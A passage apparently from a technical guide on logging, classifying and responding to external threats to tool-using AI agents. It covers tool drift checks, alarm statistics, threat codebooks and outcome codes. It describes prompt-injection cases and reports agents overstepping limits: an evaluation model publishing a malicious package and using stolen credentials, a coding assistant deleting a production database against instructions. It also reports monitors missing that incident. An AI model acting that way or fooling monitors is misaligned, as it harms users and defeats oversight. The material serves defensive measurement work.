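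Comparing descriptions can also miss changes made after an agent composes a call but before a server runs it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in two releases of GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a repository doesn't specify whether the repository is private, version 1.4.0 makes it private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. Suppose an agent reads the newer description and leaves the field out, and the operator then returns to the older version while the call is waiting for approval. The call is still valid, no error appears, and the code becomes public. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real software, using local recorders in place of GitHub. Stating the choice in the call prevented it.

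In other cases, a tool's behaviour changes but its description does not. Kim and Kang tested two versions of DBHub, a database tool, in read-only mode. The older version changed the database anyway, and the newer one refused the same call. The relevant description was identical in both versions, so its fingerprint would have matched. An operator can avoid such unnoticed changes in the tools it runs itself by keeping them on fixed versions, but it has to test the behaviour of tools that another company runs.

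### Scheduled check tasks

A scheduled check is a tool call whose correct answer the operator knows in advance. The operator of the supplier-payment agent could create a test supplier whose balance is $1,001 on the first of the month, $1,002 on the second, and so on. A program would request the balance every hour and compare it with the expected amount. Because the balance changes daily, the check also detects a tool that has frozen and keeps returning yesterday's data, which a check with a constant balance would miss.

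The check should use the agent's own login and network route, since a call from an administrator's account may succeed after the agent has lost its access. To check a tool that changes something, the operator needs a test account and a way to undo the action. The log should mark these calls as tests so that they aren't counted in the site's exposure.

How well a check works depends on how persistent the failure is. An hourly check finds a permanent failure within an hour. If an intermittent failure affects 5% of calls at random, 24 hourly checks have a 71% chance of encountering it at least once. Hourly checks will almost always miss a failure that lasts one second, which only traces of real work can reveal. A check also tests only the records it requests, so the operator would not discover that the tool had swapped the balances of two other suppliers.

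Checks that run the whole agent are harder to interpret, because an agent's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. One different result after a model update therefore does not show that the update changed anything. The operator has to run a fixed set of tasks many times before and after the update and compare the success rates. Calling a tool directly is a simpler way to find out whether the tool has changed.

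### Telling a real rise from chance

Failure counts go up and down without any change in the tool, so a site needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose that a tool normally fails on 2% of calls and that the agents call it 200 times a day. The site would expect about 4 failures a day. One day it counts 12. If the calls fail independently and the rate is still 2%, the probability of 12 or more failures is

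$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{200-k} \approx 0.0008$$

Chance alone would produce such a day about once in 1,270 days. For one tool, 12 failures are a good reason to investigate. But a site that checks 100 such tools every day can expect a false alarm about every 13 days.

Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also makes the site slower to notice a real problem. The table assumes 100 tools with 200 calls each per day, and the last two columns apply to a tool whose true failure rate has risen to 6%:

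| Failures that trigger an alarm | False alarms across the site | Chance of detecting the rise in one day | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About 3 every 4 days | 77% | 99% |
| 12 or more | 1 every 13 days | 54% | 90% |
| 14 or more | 1 every 5 to 6 months | 32% | 68% |

A threshold of 12 seems reasonable if an engineer can check an alarm in a few minutes. A site could also require two days in a row above the threshold before alerting anyone, which would remove nearly all the false alarms but delay alerts by at least a day.

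The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. If the network drops for one minute while an agent is retrying a call, that alone may produce all 12 failures. Days like that are more common than the formula predicts, so a site should first compare the formula with a few months of its own counts. Grouping failures by cause before counting them also helps. If 30 tools raise an alarm on the same morning, the engineer should check for a shared cause, which is probably present, such as the network or an expired login, before examining any of the tools.

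If the site recalculates the normal error rate every week from the latest data, a tool that gets slightly worse each week may never trigger an alarm. Using a fixed baseline from a period when someone had confirmed that the tool was working avoids this. A sudden fall in the error rate is also worth investigating, because the count includes only detected failures, so a tool that starts returning wrong values instead of errors will appear to have improved.

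## Assigning categories consistently

After a detector or a person flags a threat, a coder, who may be an employee or a language model, has to decide what kind of threat it is. If two coders would label the same flagged invoice differently, a site's totals depend partly on who did the labelling, and so does any comparison with another site.

### Why one list of categories fails

Suppose a site's codebook has five categories: poisoned document, prompt injection, supply-chain attack, tool failure and data leak. An agent obeys hidden instructions in an invoice and emails a customer list to a stranger. "Poisoned document" describes how the threat arrived, "prompt injection" how it worked, and "data leak" the harm that followed. All three labels are correct, so a coder who has to choose one loses the information in the other two, and coders will choose differently however well the site trains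 them.

Published lists can also place one cause under several categories. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A coder who knows only that someone planted instructions can't tell which of the six to enter.

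The label can also affect who learns of a case. According to *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a trade-press commentary in Global Security Mag, OpenAI first classified an incident involving its agents as model misalignment rather than as a security incident, so the public heard of it only when researchers published their findings. An incident can be both, but a single list cannot record that.

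### Four fields instead of one

The "kind of threat" field in the threat record works better as three fields: intent, mechanism and affected component. With the entry channel, which already has its own field, the coder then answers four separate questions:

| Field | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Entry channel | Where did the threat first enter the run? | Tool description, tool return, retrieved document, memory, skill, message from another agent, agent software, tool execution, run set-up |
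| Intent | Did someone mean to turn the agent from its user's task, or to do harm through it? | Hostile, accidental, unknown |
| Mechanism | What was wrong? | Planted instruction, forged data, malicious code, malformed data, outdated or conflicting information, explicit tool error, silent wrong result, late or missing reply, changed interface or permission, false description of the environment |
| Affected component | What did the threat first corrupt or disable? | The model's context, memory, a tool, the agent's software, an outside system |

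These values are a proposal. Six channels come from *ARGUS*, and the other three cover threats those six miss. "Agent software" is for content that ships inside the agent's program. "Tool execution" is for damage a tool does while returning nothing unusual. "Run set-up" is for mistakes in what the operator prepares, such as the system prompt or the network connection. Tools often return documents, so the codebook also needs a rule for which channel to assign them. One option is to reserve "retrieved document" for text the software adds to the context without a tool call.

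For the supplier-payment agent, hidden text in an invoice would be classified as a hostile planted instruction in a tool return, affecting the context. Last week's balance would be an accidental silent wrong result in a tool return, affecting the tool. An invoice with an unfamiliar bank account and no instructions would be conflicting information in a tool return, with unknown intent. If a phone call to the supplier later reveals that a thief was responsible, the coder changes the intent to "hostile" and the mechanism to "forged data", and leaves the other categories unchanged. Any loss goes in the record's outcome field.

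Intent needs its own field because many damaging cases have no attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by a security company, identified 344 verified cases of damage by agents in public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 188 (55%) involved no outside attacker. Those 188 aren't all accidental external threats, though, since some agents may have gone wrong with no outside cause.

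The amount of damage is poor evidence of intent. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security reports that there was no attacker and mentions no external threat, so on that evidence the case counts as an agent error.

Some text is planted without malice, such as a notice telling AI agents to stay away from a website. A codebook could define "hostile" as any deliberate attempt to divert an agent from its user's task. That rule is easy to apply, but it groups notices and pranks with theft. An organization whose agents often encounter such notices should probably add a separate value for them.

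### What four published vocabularies cover

Besides OWASP's list, three vocabularies are useful for comparison. Microsoft's taxonomy comes from a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by a US non-profit organisation, sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). SHIELDA is a research framework for handling exceptions (events that interrupt a program's normal operation).

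| Vocabulary | What it classifies | Room for accidental tool failures | Main gap for threat records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Security risks, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and cascading failures | Little, though a fault that spreads between agents could count as a cascading failure | Ordinary faults within one run |
| Microsoft's taxonomy, version 2.0 | Ways in which agent systems fail, drawing on a year of simulated attacks | None in the seven categories added in 2026 | A separate field for intent |
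| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | None | Anything without an attacker |
| SHIELDA | 36 types of exception in 12 parts of an agent system | Several types | Detail about attacks |

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the June 2026 revision, which added seven categories: supply-chain compromise, goal hijacking, false claims of authority between agents, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, contamination of a session's context, abuse of MCP and plugins, and disclosure of a system's internal design. A hostile MCP server whose tool description redirects the agent fits at least three of these, because supply-chain compromise describes the route of the attack, abuse of MCP and plugins the technology, and goal hijacking the result. Microsoft intends the taxonomy for threat modelling, where a team that considers the same attack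 under two headings loses only some time. Someone classifying incidents, however, has to count the attack twice or choose a category arbitrarily.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers accidental failures most fully. Its list of types comes from a review of 55 studies. "Unavailable tool" covers outages and usage limits, and "protocol mismatch" covers changes to outside services. "Tool output exception" covers silent failures, such as a calculator that returns wrong sums without an error. The list has no separate type for late replies.

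Some of SHIELDA's types are hard to tell apart. A vision tool that mistakes a tomato for an apple appears as an example under "tool output exception", "API response malformation" and "error propagation". "Tool invocation exception" includes both badly formed calls by the agent, which are agent errors, and valid calls to a tool that times out, which are external threats. "Memory poisoning" includes notes from failed tasks as well as text from attackers. Zhou and colleagues designed the types for selecting a repair, and two causes can have the same repair. A site that wants to count threats would have to add the intent field and split some of the types.

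None of the four can replace the local fields. ATLAS is probably the best source of detail about hostile mechanisms, and SHIELDA about accidental ones.

### Mapping a local code to a shared one

A site that wants to share its records can add a shared category next to its own code. It should keep the original code, because the shared category is often broader. For example, a site might have 40 records of planted instructions in documents, 25 of poisoned memory entries and 10 of hostile tool descriptions. Under SHIELDA all 75 could become "external attack". If the site kept only that label, nobody could recover the three original counts.

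Each mapping should name the vocabulary and its edition, and note how closely the two categories match:

| Local code | Shared category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction in a tool description | Microsoft 2.0: MCP / plugin abuse | Shared category is broader |
| Planted instruction in a tool description | SHIELDA 2025: external attack | Shared category is broader |
| Silent wrong result | SHIELDA 2025: tool output exception | Shared category is broader |
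| Silent wrong result | MITRE ATLAS, edition in use | No match |

Coders can enter "No match" when no category fits. A coder who forces an accidental failure into the nearest attack category will make the site appear to have been attacked.

The edition matters because the same number can refer to different risks. In OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, "unbounded consumption" (uncontrolled use of computing resources) moved from number 10 in 2025 to number 6 in 2026, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. A record that contains only "OWASP LLM 10" is therefore ambiguous.

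The mappings are easiest to keep in a separate table. When a vocabulary changes, the site then edits a few lines of that table instead of thousands of records. The table can also hold mappings to public catalogues with their own coding schemes, such as the Agent Incident Registry.

### Four hard cases

The following table applies the four fields to four real cases. The accounting agent has two rows because different causes in one run get separate records.

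| Case | Entry channel | Intent | Mechanism | Affected component | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, after fifteen clean versions | Tool execution | Hostile | Malicious code | Tool | None reported |
| Amazon Q extension, version 1.84 | Agent software | Hostile | Planted instruction | Agent software | None reported |
| Evaluation agent that published a package | Run set-up | Accidental | False description of the environment | Context | Published malicious code and used stolen credentials |
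| Accounting agent, bad ledger value | Tool return | Accidental | Malformed data | Context | Repeated paid calls in a loop |
| Accounting agent, failed formatting tool | Tool return | Accidental | Explicit tool error | Tool | The same loop |

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through an MCP server. According to Help Net Security, its developer released fifteen harmless versions and then added one line of code that leaked data. That line was the external threat. An agent that sent the email its user wanted made no error, and its context may have contained no sign of the leak. The threat could therefore cause harm without being mismanaged in the strict sense, so the outcome field has to record agent error and harm separately.

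Agents that used the first fifteen versions encountered no malicious code, so labeling those versions hostile would inflate the number of encounters, even if the developer planned the leak from the start. The coder can separate these runs from runs with later versions only if the record includes the tool's version.

TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* describes how an outsider used a badly restricted access token to tamper with the code editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding agent. The outsider added a command for the agent to wipe the user's system and delete cloud resources. Amazon shipped the command in version 1.84 on 17 July 2025, and that version remained available until 19 July. In its postmortem, Amazon found that a syntax error would have stopped the command from working. A person claiming to have written the command said they had disabled it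 on purpose, to expose weak security.

The threat was a planted instruction, and no agent error is known. The label "hostile" is defensible even if the claimed motive is true, because someone without permission wrote an instruction to destroy users' files. The motive can go in a note. It is less clear whether any run encountered the threat, because the syntax error may have kept the command from reaching a run. Installing version 1.84 therefore counts as exposure, and recording an encounter would require a trace from that installation.

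Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model found setup instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

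The external threat was the false statement about the internet, together with the open connection. The setup instructions look like an indirect prompt injection, but they were addressed to staff, and the agent didn't follow them. It correctly understood that the package was missing and used that fact to plan an attack. A codebook could settle such cases with a rule that information counts as a threat only if it misleads the agent, is meant to redirect it or stops something from working. Under that rule, the instructions would not get a separate record.

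In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than to a failure of alignment. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic's later assessment found biased reasoning and recklessness on the agent's part. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The misconfiguration was real, but the agent explained away good evidence of it.

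The label "supply-chain attack" can also hide whether an agent wrote malicious software or received it. SC Media, summarising an OWASP review of incidents, applies the label to the action of the evaluation agent, which wrote the software. The label also fits postmark-mcp, where agents received it. The AI Incident Database (2026) avoids part of this confusion with separate fields for the system's developer, its deployer and the parties harmed.

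An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* takes the case from a report by the security company Mandiant. The article mentions no attacker or outside trigger, so a coder with no other source should enter the external threat as "unknown", not "none".

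A second account does name a trigger. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent found a corrupted empty value in a ledger, called a formatting tool that failed, and then kept trying to correct the record. If this is right, there were two accidental threats, and the agent's error was to continue instead of stopping or asking for help. Churchill's post is on a company blog and cites the same Mandiant report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The coder should check the trigger against Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) and mark the two rows as provisional until then.

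Hostile content can cause the same kind of loop. In a Forcepoint simulation described by SC Media, a poisoned source kept giving a research agent more topics to investigate, and the agent made 500 tool calls before reaching the demonstration's cap. Both cases could go under "unbounded consumption", and a spending limit would help with both. Only the intent and mechanism fields would show that this one needs protection against attackers and the earlier one needs better handling of bad data.

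### Measuring agreement between coders

A codebook that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. To test it, two people label the same records without consulting each other. Suppose they code the intent of 200 records and get these results:

| | Coder B: hostile | Coder B: accidental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: hostile | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Coder A: accidental | 15 | 130 | 145 |
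| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 records, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both coders choose "accidental" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. Each coder used "hostile" for 27.5% of records and "accidental" for 72.5%, so

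$$p_e = 0.275^2 + 0.725^2 \approx 0.601$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.601}{1 - 0.601} \approx 0.62$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 200 records, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.62 runs from about 0.50 to 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but whether 0.62 is good enough depends on the purpose. Each coder labelled 55 records hostile, so a monthly total would look the same whichever coder did the work. But they both labelled only 40 of the same records hostile, which is a problem if the site investigates every hostile record.

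Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. Suppose the coders again agree on 170 records and split the other 30 evenly, but only 2 of the 170 are hostile. Agreement is still 85%, but kappa falls to about 0.04. The coders rarely agree on which records are hostile, but the many easy accidental records keep overall agreement high. Since hostile threats are rare at many sites, a test sample should include extra records that a detector or a coder has flagged as possibly hostile. Adding those records changes kappa, so the site should publish the full table with it.

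The pattern of disagreement helps to show what to fix. If coder A had labelled all 30 disputed records hostile and coder B had labelled them all accidental, kappa would be about 0.63, almost the same as before. The coders would probably be using different definitions, and one clearer sentence in the codebook might settle most of the disputes. If the disagreements run equally in both directions, that suggests the records themselves are ambiguous, and perhaps "unknown" should have been an option.

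Agreement between coders needs to be tested separately for each field. If coders agree on 90% of records for each of the four fields, and their disagreements are independent across fields, they will agree on all four for only about 66% of records. After discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook, the coders should test it on new records, since they already know the answers for the old ones.

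High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Two coders who believe that every instruction in a document is an attack will both mislabel the evaluation agent's setup instructions as one.

### Language models as coders

A language model can code far more records than people can, as GPT-4o did for the MCP-Injector study. A site should test a model as it would any other coder, by comparing its labels with people's labels on records the model hasn't seen. Comparing the labels from two copies of the same model mainly measures how repeatable its answers are, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

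Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify text in its investigation of the evaluation incidents. It could not check every label by hand, and warns that some classifiers may be badly designed or calibrated. It has more confidence in comparisons between experimental conditions than in absolute rates from one classifier. Threat records need the same caution. If a model wrongly labels the same share of harmless documents as hostile every month, the monthly trend may still be useful even though the rate is too high. A comparison between two sites is less reliable, because the model may make more mistakes on one site's documents.

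An agent's explanations can mislead the model that reviews them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A model that codes threats should therefore fill in the four fields from the outside content and the tool calls before it reads the agent's reasoning. Planted text in the record could also redirect the model, so it should have no tools and should choose from a fixed list of answers.

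People can correct a model's totals by checking a sample of each label. Suppose a model codes 10,000 records and labels 600 hostile and 9,400 accidental. People check 200 from each group:

- Of the 200 "hostile" labels, 150 are right (75%), which implies about 450 hostile records in that group.
- Of the 200 "accidental" labels, 4 should have been "hostile" (2%), which implies about 188 more in that group.

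The corrected total of about 638 is close to the model's 600 only because the model's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The correction is also imprecise because, with 4 mistakes in 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The accidental group could therefore contain roughly 50 to 470 hostile records. Checking more "accidental" labels would narrow the estimate most.

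The model's version and instructions are part of the coding method, so each record should include both. When either changes, the site should have the model recode a fixed set of records whose correct labels people have already agreed on.

### Revising the codebook and recoding old records

Labels change because the evidence or the definitions change. New evidence changed the label in a case study by Zhou and colleagues, in which a coding agent tried to change a protected file on GitHub and GitHub rejected the change. The framework first classified the event as a protocol mismatch, which is a problem with an outside system. Tracing the file name back through the log showed that the agent's own plan had included the forbidden change. GitHub had responded correctly to an agent error, so a site that kept the first label would wrongly count the event as an external threat.

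A correction should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. For the evaluation agent, the history might read:

| Date | Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | Cause of agent error | Reasonable false belief about the environment | First review of the transcript |
| 10 September 2026 | Cause of agent error | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Later tests on edited versions of the transcript |

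The four threat fields stay the same because the misconfiguration was accidental in both accounts. If the record had allowed only one category, the coder would have had to replace "operational failure" with "alignment failure", and the misconfiguration would not have been counted.

When a definition changes, the site has to find out how much of any change in its totals comes from the new wording. Suppose a site records 120 hostile threats in April. In May it adopts a new definition that no longer counts notices telling agents to stay away, and it records 80. If coders apply the new definition to April's records and find 84 threats, then the new definition accounts for 36 of the drop of 40, and a change in what the agents encountered accounts for the other 4. If April has too many records to recode, coders can estimate the effect by recoding a random sample.

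When a new edition merges categories, such as "explicit tool error" and "late or missing reply", software can convert the old records. Splitting a category requires someone to look at the evidence again, and by then the site may have deleted the trace. It is therefore safer to start with narrow local categories and combine them for publication. If the evidence is gone, the coder should keep the old label with its edition and enter "unknown" under the new one.

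## Responding to a threat and recording the outcome

An agent that encounters an external threat can ignore the hostile content and continue, retry the call, use another tool, ask a person, or stop. The right choice depends on the threat, so a threat record has to include both what the agent did and what happened as a result.

### Choosing a response

| What the agent meets | Suitable response | Mistake to avoid |
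|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Ignore the instruction, continue the user's task and report the text | Abandoning the task, which would let any attacker halt the agent's work |
| Suspected forged data | Check it against a trusted record, or ask a person | Asking the sender, who may be the attacker |
| Transient fault in a lookup | Wait, then retry a few times | Giving up after one failure |
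| Timeout on a payment or other action | Find out whether the action took effect before retrying | Retrying at once |
| Permanent fault | Use another tool, or stop and report | Retrying until time or money runs out |
| Changed interface | Correct the call | Repeating the old call |
| Revoked permission | Stop and tell the operator | Looking for a way around the restriction |
| Suspected silent failure | Compare with an independent source, or ask a person | Calling the same tool again |

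Agents are much better at retrying than at anything else in the table. ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Tools Fail*, has 400 tasks. Retrying counts as recovery from a transient fault. For a permanent fault, the agent has to switch to another tool, or stop if no other tool would work. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

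| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing failed. When there was a transient explicit error, it completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it, so it could evidently handle the error but often didn't without the warning.

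More specific advice can make agents less likely to succeed. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), Gupta had agents create reports in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, while some of their calls failed. When an agent tried to finish early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral message inviting it to take another turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message and 124 with the advice. In 20 pairs of runs, only the neutral version succeeded. In all 20, the server had returned an instruction to wait one or five seconds, and the advised agent gave up instead. This may be because the advice ended by telling agents to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked, but Gupta could not isolate the cause. A revised policy, which also gave agents more information about what had already happened, did better than neutral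 messages in a later test.

The position of an error message in the conversation also affects how an agent responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* found that when a transient error stayed inside the tool result, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Restating the error in a new user message, with a sentence of guidance, raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. A threat record should therefore identify the error-handling software and its version, because changing that software can alter an agent's responses even if the model stays the same.

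Many benchmarks give an agent no credit for stopping when nothing else would work. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, designed tasks for all three cases (retry, switch, stop) but could score only the first two, because the underlying benchmarks reward task completion. In a severe test where about 40% of calls could go wrong, performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Giving one small model notes on past recoveries and alternative tools raised its success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. The notes helped most with explicit errors, but the model did slightly worse with them when results contained false facts.

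A program can work out much of an agent's response from the trace. *SciAgentGym* (2026) uses four measures: whether the agent changed its action after an error, whether it fixed the call with the same tool, whether it succeeded with a different one, and whether it avoided repeating a call that failed again. A changed action may not be a better one, since the right response to a brief outage is to repeat the same call, and it doesn't show that the agent understood the problem. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models changed their plan after a fault more often than similar models without reasoning, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

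### When a retry repeats an action

If an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, a retry may repeat the action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 workflows, including payments, messages and database changes. The agents' software retried any failed call up to three times, and in 53% of 960 trials it produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge for one subscription. When a fault occurred before the tool had changed anything, retries caused no duplicates in the trials that the agents could otherwise complete.

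The usual way to prevent duplicates is to attach an idempotency key to each request, a code that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose servers supported them. Most of the other servers ignored the keys, so duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials overall. Before allowing automatic retries, an operator should find out which of its tools support keys.

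### What an MCP error result contains

Software can choose a response automatically only if it knows what went wrong. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, audited how much of this an MCP result reveals on its own. Mehan drew a sample of 54 code repositories from the MCP registry, 15 of which advertised a server that anyone could reach. Ten of the servers responded, and low-risk test calls to them produced 21 failures. For each result, Mehan asked six questions, first using only the fixed fields that software can read reliably, then also interpreting the text:

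| Question | Answered by fixed fields | Answered with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Did the call fail? | 18 | 21 |
| What general kind of response is suitable? | 8 | 19 |
| What was the cause? | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, input or login was at fault? | 0 | 18 |
| What corrected call would work? | 0 | 0 |
| Is it safe to repeat the call, and when? | 0 | 0 |

Software could usually detect the failure, but finding the cause required interpreting the text. In three cases, even the failure was visible only in the text. No result showed whether a retry was safe, and the July 2026 version of MCP has no standard field for that in an ordinary tool error.

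The audit is small, and Mehan did all the coding alone. Twenty of the 21 failures came from deliberately bad requests, such as calls to nonexistent tools, which would count as agent errors here. The sample has no timeouts, rate limits or half-finished actions, the cases where advice about retrying matters most. But the field missing from the standard affects those cases too.

Mehan suggests adding a separate block of machine-readable fields for the cause of a failure and whether a retry is safe. The agent's software would still have to check them, since a faulty or hostile server could falsely mark a retry as safe. Until such fields exist, operators can keep their own list of tools that the software may call again without checking.

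### Replaying a run with one response changed

To find out how an agent responds to a particular threat, a developer can repeat a run and change only one thing. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a program that does this in up to three runs:

1. The agent performs the task with working tools, and the program saves every response.
2. The agent performs it again. The program replays the saved responses but replaces one with a fault. If the agent then makes a call with no saved response, the call goes to the real tool.
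3. The developer adds a fix, such as automatic retries, and the program runs the task with the same fault.

The program includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types are execution faults, such as timeouts. Four are silent data faults (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data). The rest are attacks, such as planted instructions. Five agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Execution faults (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
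|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Silent data faults were the main weakness of every agent. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. The result included the year, but three of the five agents still presented the figure as current.

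In AgentCheck, retries helped Llama with execution faults but did almost nothing for silent ones. Its score rose from 3 out of 10 to 10 on timeouts, but went from 4 to 3 on stale data. Its score on refused permissions also rose from 3 to 10, but that gain seems overstated because a real refusal would normally recur on the next call, and the retry in the test apparently reached a working tool. The test therefore shows that retries help with brief faults, but it does not show that they restore lost access.

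Small differences in these scores mean little. Without a fix, Llama passed one of the ten irrelevant-answer scenarios in the main comparison and three in the baseline for the retry test. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis. Several of the models are also well behind the current frontier, but the pattern agrees with ToolMaze, which tested newer models.

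### From detection to a rule that prevents recurrence

If an agent has already done something unsafe, the response has to include repairing the damage. Agent Incident Response, a framework that Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe in *AIR*, handles this with rules in plain language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and instructions for putting things right. In one example, a code agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder:

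1. *Detection.* After each tool call, the software selects the rules whose trigger names that tool. The agent inspects its environment and judges whether a rule's condition holds, in this case whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
2. *Containment.* The agent follows the rule's instructions and deletes the copy.
3. *Recovery.* It confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and then ends the original task.
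4. *Prevention*, which the paper calls eradication. The agent writes a new rule against plans to copy files from system folders into user folders. In later runs, the software checks each plan against this rule and blocks a match before any tool runs.

Xiao and colleagues tested the framework on three agents that used GPT-5. They call every unsafe event an incident, even if it harmed no real party. Most of their tasks were risky requests from the user, so only some of the events, such as those involving phishing pages, began with an external threat.

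| Agent | Unsafe events | Detected | Repaired | Blocked by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that could be reversed | 535 |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The researchers also ran one sample of tasks three times, letting the framework add or refine rules as it went. Unsafe events fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the robot, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. Nine rules were enough for the code agent, so each must have covered several similar tasks. But every round used the same tasks, so the result is much better evidence that the rules stop known events than that they stop new ones.

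The researchers wrote the detection rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, and an operator won't have such a description of its next threat. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the code agent fell to about 85%. In 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, such as deleting sensitive files, nothing could reverse the effect. The framework flagged none of 50 harmless robot tasks, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Because the agent checks its own work, a planted instruction that has misled it could also distort the check.

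### Outcome codes

A threat that does no harm may have met a good agent or a good filter, or it may never have been able to work. Merging these cases makes it impossible to tell which safeguard deserves the credit. The codes below are a proposal for the record's outcome field:

| Code | Meaning | Example from the supplier-payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable | The threat could not have worked, whatever the agent decided | Hidden text orders the use of a tool that the agent doesn't have |
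| Filtered | Another safeguard removed the threat before the model read it | A filter strips the hidden text |
| Handled | The agent noticed the threat and responded suitably | It pays the account on file and reports the text |
| No effect | The threat reached the model and no error followed, but nothing shows that the agent noticed | It pays the account on file and says nothing |
| Error, stopped | The agent made an error, and something prevented any consequence | A permission check refuses the payment |
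| Error, consequence | The agent's error had an effect outside the run | The thief receives the money |
| Consequence without error | The threat had an effect although the agent did nothing wrong | An email tool secretly copies messages to a stranger |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't settle the outcome | The trace has expired |

"Ignored by the agent" covers two outcomes, "handled" and "no effect", which need separate codes because an agent that ignored one text by luck may obey the next. The coder should enter "incapable" only when there is a definite reason the text could not have worked, such as the syntax error in the Amazon Q extension. If a filter removes an untested text, the coder should enter "filtered" and leave open whether the text could have worked.

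Three more facts belong in fields of their own:

- *Realized harm.* A duplicate payment is a consequence, but the supplier may return the money the same day.
- *Task completion.* In Mehan's audit, stopping was a safe response to all 21 failures, so a site that records only safety would give a perfect score to an agent that always stops.
- *Accuracy of the agent's report.* An agent can leave everything in the right state and still give a wrong account of what it did.

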